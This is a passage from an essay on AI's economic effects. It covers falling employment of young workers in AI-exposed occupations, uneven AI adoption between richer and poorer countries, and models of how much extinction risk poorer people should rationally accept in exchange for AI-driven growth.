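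Young workers did worse. In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11%, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers show no similar gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help them work.

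Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these patterns don't prove that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

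Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for remote work. This makes remote work unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they used figures for whole occupations, so they couldn't tell how any particular employer trains its staff. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

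If AI is responsible, the first people it harms will be hard to compensate, because the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals. A graduate who never gets a first job has no lost wage to claim for and often no right to unemployment insurance, and she may never know whether AI was the reason.

The effect on how income is divided is even less clear. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find more change in employment than in basic pay. Workers' share of output in American business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. But it has been declining since about 2000, long before generative AI, so most of the fall must have other causes.

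People in richer countries also use AI more. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, while India's was about a quarter of the predicted level and Nigeria's a fifth. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14% in the "Global South", a slightly wider gap than six months before. Both companies rely partly on data from their own products, so the figures are uncertain. Even 14% is a large share for a technology that had been popular for only three years, which supports the view that software can spread quickly. However, people benefit less from using a chatbot than from owning part of the company that makes it.

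### Whether the poor should accept more risk

Jones and Bostrom both concluded that poorer people should accept more risk of extinction because they have more to gain. Both conclusions depend on poorer people receiving those gains.

In Jones's simple model, with a risk aversion of 2 and a 2% annual risk of extinction, people who consume half as much as the average American should accept the AI only if it makes their own consumption grow by more than 5% a year. The average American would need growth of more than 12%. If AI raises growth to 10% in rich countries but a poorer country gets only half of that, people there who face the 5% threshold have no reason to take the risk.

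The model doesn't work for the very poor. Its formula sets the value of life at zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh as much as the average American, or about $5,700 a year. Well over half of humanity lives on less than that. Taken literally, the formula implies that these people have nothing to lose from extinction, which is absurd, because poor people value their lives and go to great lengths to protect them. We can use the model to show that a moderately poorer country has more to gain from growth, but we can't use it to determine how much danger a farmer in Malawi should accept.

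The same condition applies to medical benefits. The 7% threshold for a cancer cure holds only if the cure reaches everyone. If it reached only a third of those who would otherwise die of cancer, the average gain would fall from three years of life to about one, and the threshold would fall to about 2.4%. For someone who would never get the cure or any other benefit, the threshold is zero.

The people who would bear the danger also don't control it. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, and developers, governments and regulators most responsible for reducing them. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, which the survey defined broadly, above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment.

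Poor countries could still have good reason to want the technology. A cheap pill that cured most cancers would help them more than most foreign aid does, if anyone were licensed to copy it and there were money to distribute it. The licences and money for HIV drugs came years after the drugs themselves. A government deciding now would have a much stronger case for accepting the risk to its people if the licences and money were in place before the launch.
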